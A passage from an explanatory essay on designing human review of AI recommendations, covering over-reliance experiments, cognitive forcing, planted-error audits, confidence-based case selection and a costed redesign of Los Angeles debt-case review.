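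| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| A recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not significant, so people who had to request the evidence may have scored poorly by chance. But there was no sign of the hoped-for benefit, and they were slower. Only 63 per cent of them requested the evidence every time. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the person's characteristics, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. This measure is crude, but it suggests that a machine can take over the interpretation even when it gives no verdict. Le and colleagues displayed evidence without waiting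 for a request, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. Two radiologists who each make ten mistakes are equally accurate, but it matters to patients if one misses eight bleeds and the other misses two. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied 290 people and found no difference in performance between the two kinds of system. Recommendations still made people want less evidence before deciding, which changed the errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Miller has a stake in the idea, so an independent replication would be welcome.

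### Making people stop and think

Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer at a glance. Others show the AI's answer only on request or after a delay, such as 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021. According to Kornowicz's summary, the designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve performance compared with an ordinary display of recommendation and explanation. This is unsurprising given the break-even formula, because a person who hesitates over every answer will also reject some right ones.

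Another design gives people the machine's explanation but not its answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina found that people made better decisions this way and learned more from the task. The design did badly in the house-price experiment, where people who saw evidence for an unnamed prediction rejected 41 per cent of the correct predictions. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the earlier study pointed more plainly to an answer. People ignore an explanation if they can't work out what it is about.

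Mitchell and colleagues propose prompts for high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", and a separate check before an agent does anything consequential. They cite research on other systems but report no trial of their own. They also acknowledge that users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, which gives a company little reason to keep them. Users of coding agents already click through most permission requests, and people would presumably click through a reflective question too if it appeared on every screen.

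It may be better to give reviewers advice less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it predicts the advice is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with advice on every case, and it helped them learn. When it gave no advice, they interpreted the evidence themselves, without taking extra time.

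### Checking the reviewer

Any of these designs can decay into routine, so an organisation needs to know whether its reviewers are still catching errors. Overrides are the obvious thing to examine, because they leave a record, but they miss half the story. Take the reviewer who repairs 44 per cent of a machine's errors and spoils 10 per cent of its right answers. If she reviews 1,000 cases and the machine is right in 900, the year looks like this:

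| Her decision | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 134 | 44 | 90 |
| Agree | 866 | 810 | 56 |

A manager who audited only the reviewer's overrides would learn that she overrules the machine too often, but he would find none of the 56 errors she let through. Checking 100 of her agreements at random would turn up about six of those errors. He needs both audits to estimate whether her review is worth having.

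Planted errors are a quicker way to measure how much a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, and suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for a reviewer who misses too many. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 11 of 25, her true rate could be from about 25 to 63 per cent, and even 100 planted errors, at the same catch rate, leave a range of about 34 to 54 per cent. Using the results to judge a team or a screen design is therefore fairer than using them to rank individuals. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since obvious mistakes would inflate everyone's score, and someone must remove them before they affect a patient or a debtor.

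Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may make them easier to notice, and it gives an employer something to reward, as Yin and colleagues proposed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These are harder to interpret. A radiologist may speed up because she has stopped looking or because she has become good at it, and only a test with known errors can distinguish the two. Recording these signs is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. Once reviewers know that speed counts against them, some will leave the window open longer without looking more carefully.

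Rotating reviewers could reduce fatigue, and regular practice without AI could help them keep their skills, but there is little direct evidence for either in this setting. If AI raises the detection rate for growths in colonoscopy by 8 percentage points, switching it off for one examination in 20 would lower the average rate by 0.4 points. A hospital that chose those examinations at random could also use them to track how well its doctors perform without AI.

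### Reviewing only some cases

After their first attempt, the graders in the workshops wanted to check only some of the tests. They proposed checking answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, narrow fails, and the marks the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". The AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and an error would matter more when a student has narrowly failed. Faas and colleagues also report that two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests, because a button on every test can lead people to mark every test.

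Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach on factual statements and found that sending reviewers only the cases where the AI was uncertain beat both human review of every case and the AI alone. The objection is that the AI's confidence then determines what the reviewer sees. If a model makes high-confidence errors about patients over 80, the reviewer will never see those cases, and her record on the cases she does receive will look excellent.

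The best approach is to give reviewers some cases that the machine didn't choose. If the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a random sample of 40 of the cases it decided alone has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance is only 33 per cent, so rare failures take longer to find. Sampling each group of patients separately also helps, because an overall sample would include very few of the errors confined to a small group. Reviewers should assess the sampled cases without knowing what the machine decided.

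Selecting which cases a reviewer sees can also change how she judges them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms by risk gives a radiologist a list with an unusually high share of cancers, which may shift her threshold for raising an alarm without her noticing. Some shift is reasonable, since each image on that list is more likely to show cancer. But she can no longer use benchmarks from ordinary lists to judge whether she is recalling too many women.

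### A redesigned review of debt cases

The Los Angeles default judgments are a useful example of how several remedies might fit together, because the trial supplies most of the numbers. The law students saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and quotation together. A redesigned screen would first show only the quotation. To check the time limit, the attorney would read the sentence that gives the last payment date, compare that date with the filing date and the four-year limit, and record her own verdict before seeing the assistant's. The assistant would still search for the evidence, where the trial found the largest gains, and the attorney would interpret it.

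If the complaint and a bank statement gave different dates, the screen would show both passages. If the assistant found nothing, it would list the pages it had searched so the reviewer could look elsewhere. If the two verdicts differed, she would have to open the original page before making a final choice. A colleague would settle any disagreement that could stop the judgment.

She would do this for the five requirements in the table of results. The other two are a document showing that the debtor agreed to the debt and a sworn declaration supporting the claim. All 188 cases that the researchers' annotators checked met both, so she would look at these two only when the assistant flagged them.

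The court currently spends about 2,000 hours a year on 30,000 cases. The estimate below uses the students' average times and assumes that judging first adds no time, as was the case for the veterinary radiologists.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five requirements, quotation first | 3 minutes a case | 1,500 |
| Flags on the other two | 2,100 flags, 37 seconds each | 20 |
| Disagreements | 15% of 150,000 verdicts, 1 minute each | 375 |
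| Planted errors | 600 extra cases, 3 minutes each | 30 |
| Full audits of finished cases | 600 cases, 14 minutes each | 140 |
| Practice without the assistant | 600 cases, 3 extra minutes each | 30 |
| Total | | About 2,100 |

That is 5 per cent more than the court spends now. The disagreement rate assumes that the attorney is wrong on 7 per cent of verdicts and the assistant on 9 per cent, its average for these five requirements, and that their errors are unrelated. Both would then be wrong on 0.6 per cent of verdicts, compared with the 8 per cent that students with the assistant got wrong in the trial. The real figure would certainly be higher, because some disagreements would end in the wrong verdict, and because the attorney and the assistant would read the same quotations, so a badly chosen passage could mislead them both. The audits are there to catch this, so the auditor should work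 from the full file without the assistant.

The riskiest step is to stop routine checks of the sworn declaration. With no failures in 188 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.6 per cent, or about 480 cases a year. Nobody knows whether the assistant would notice a missing declaration, because none were missing in the trial. The court could test this before changing anything by removing the declarations from copies of old files and running the assistant on them.
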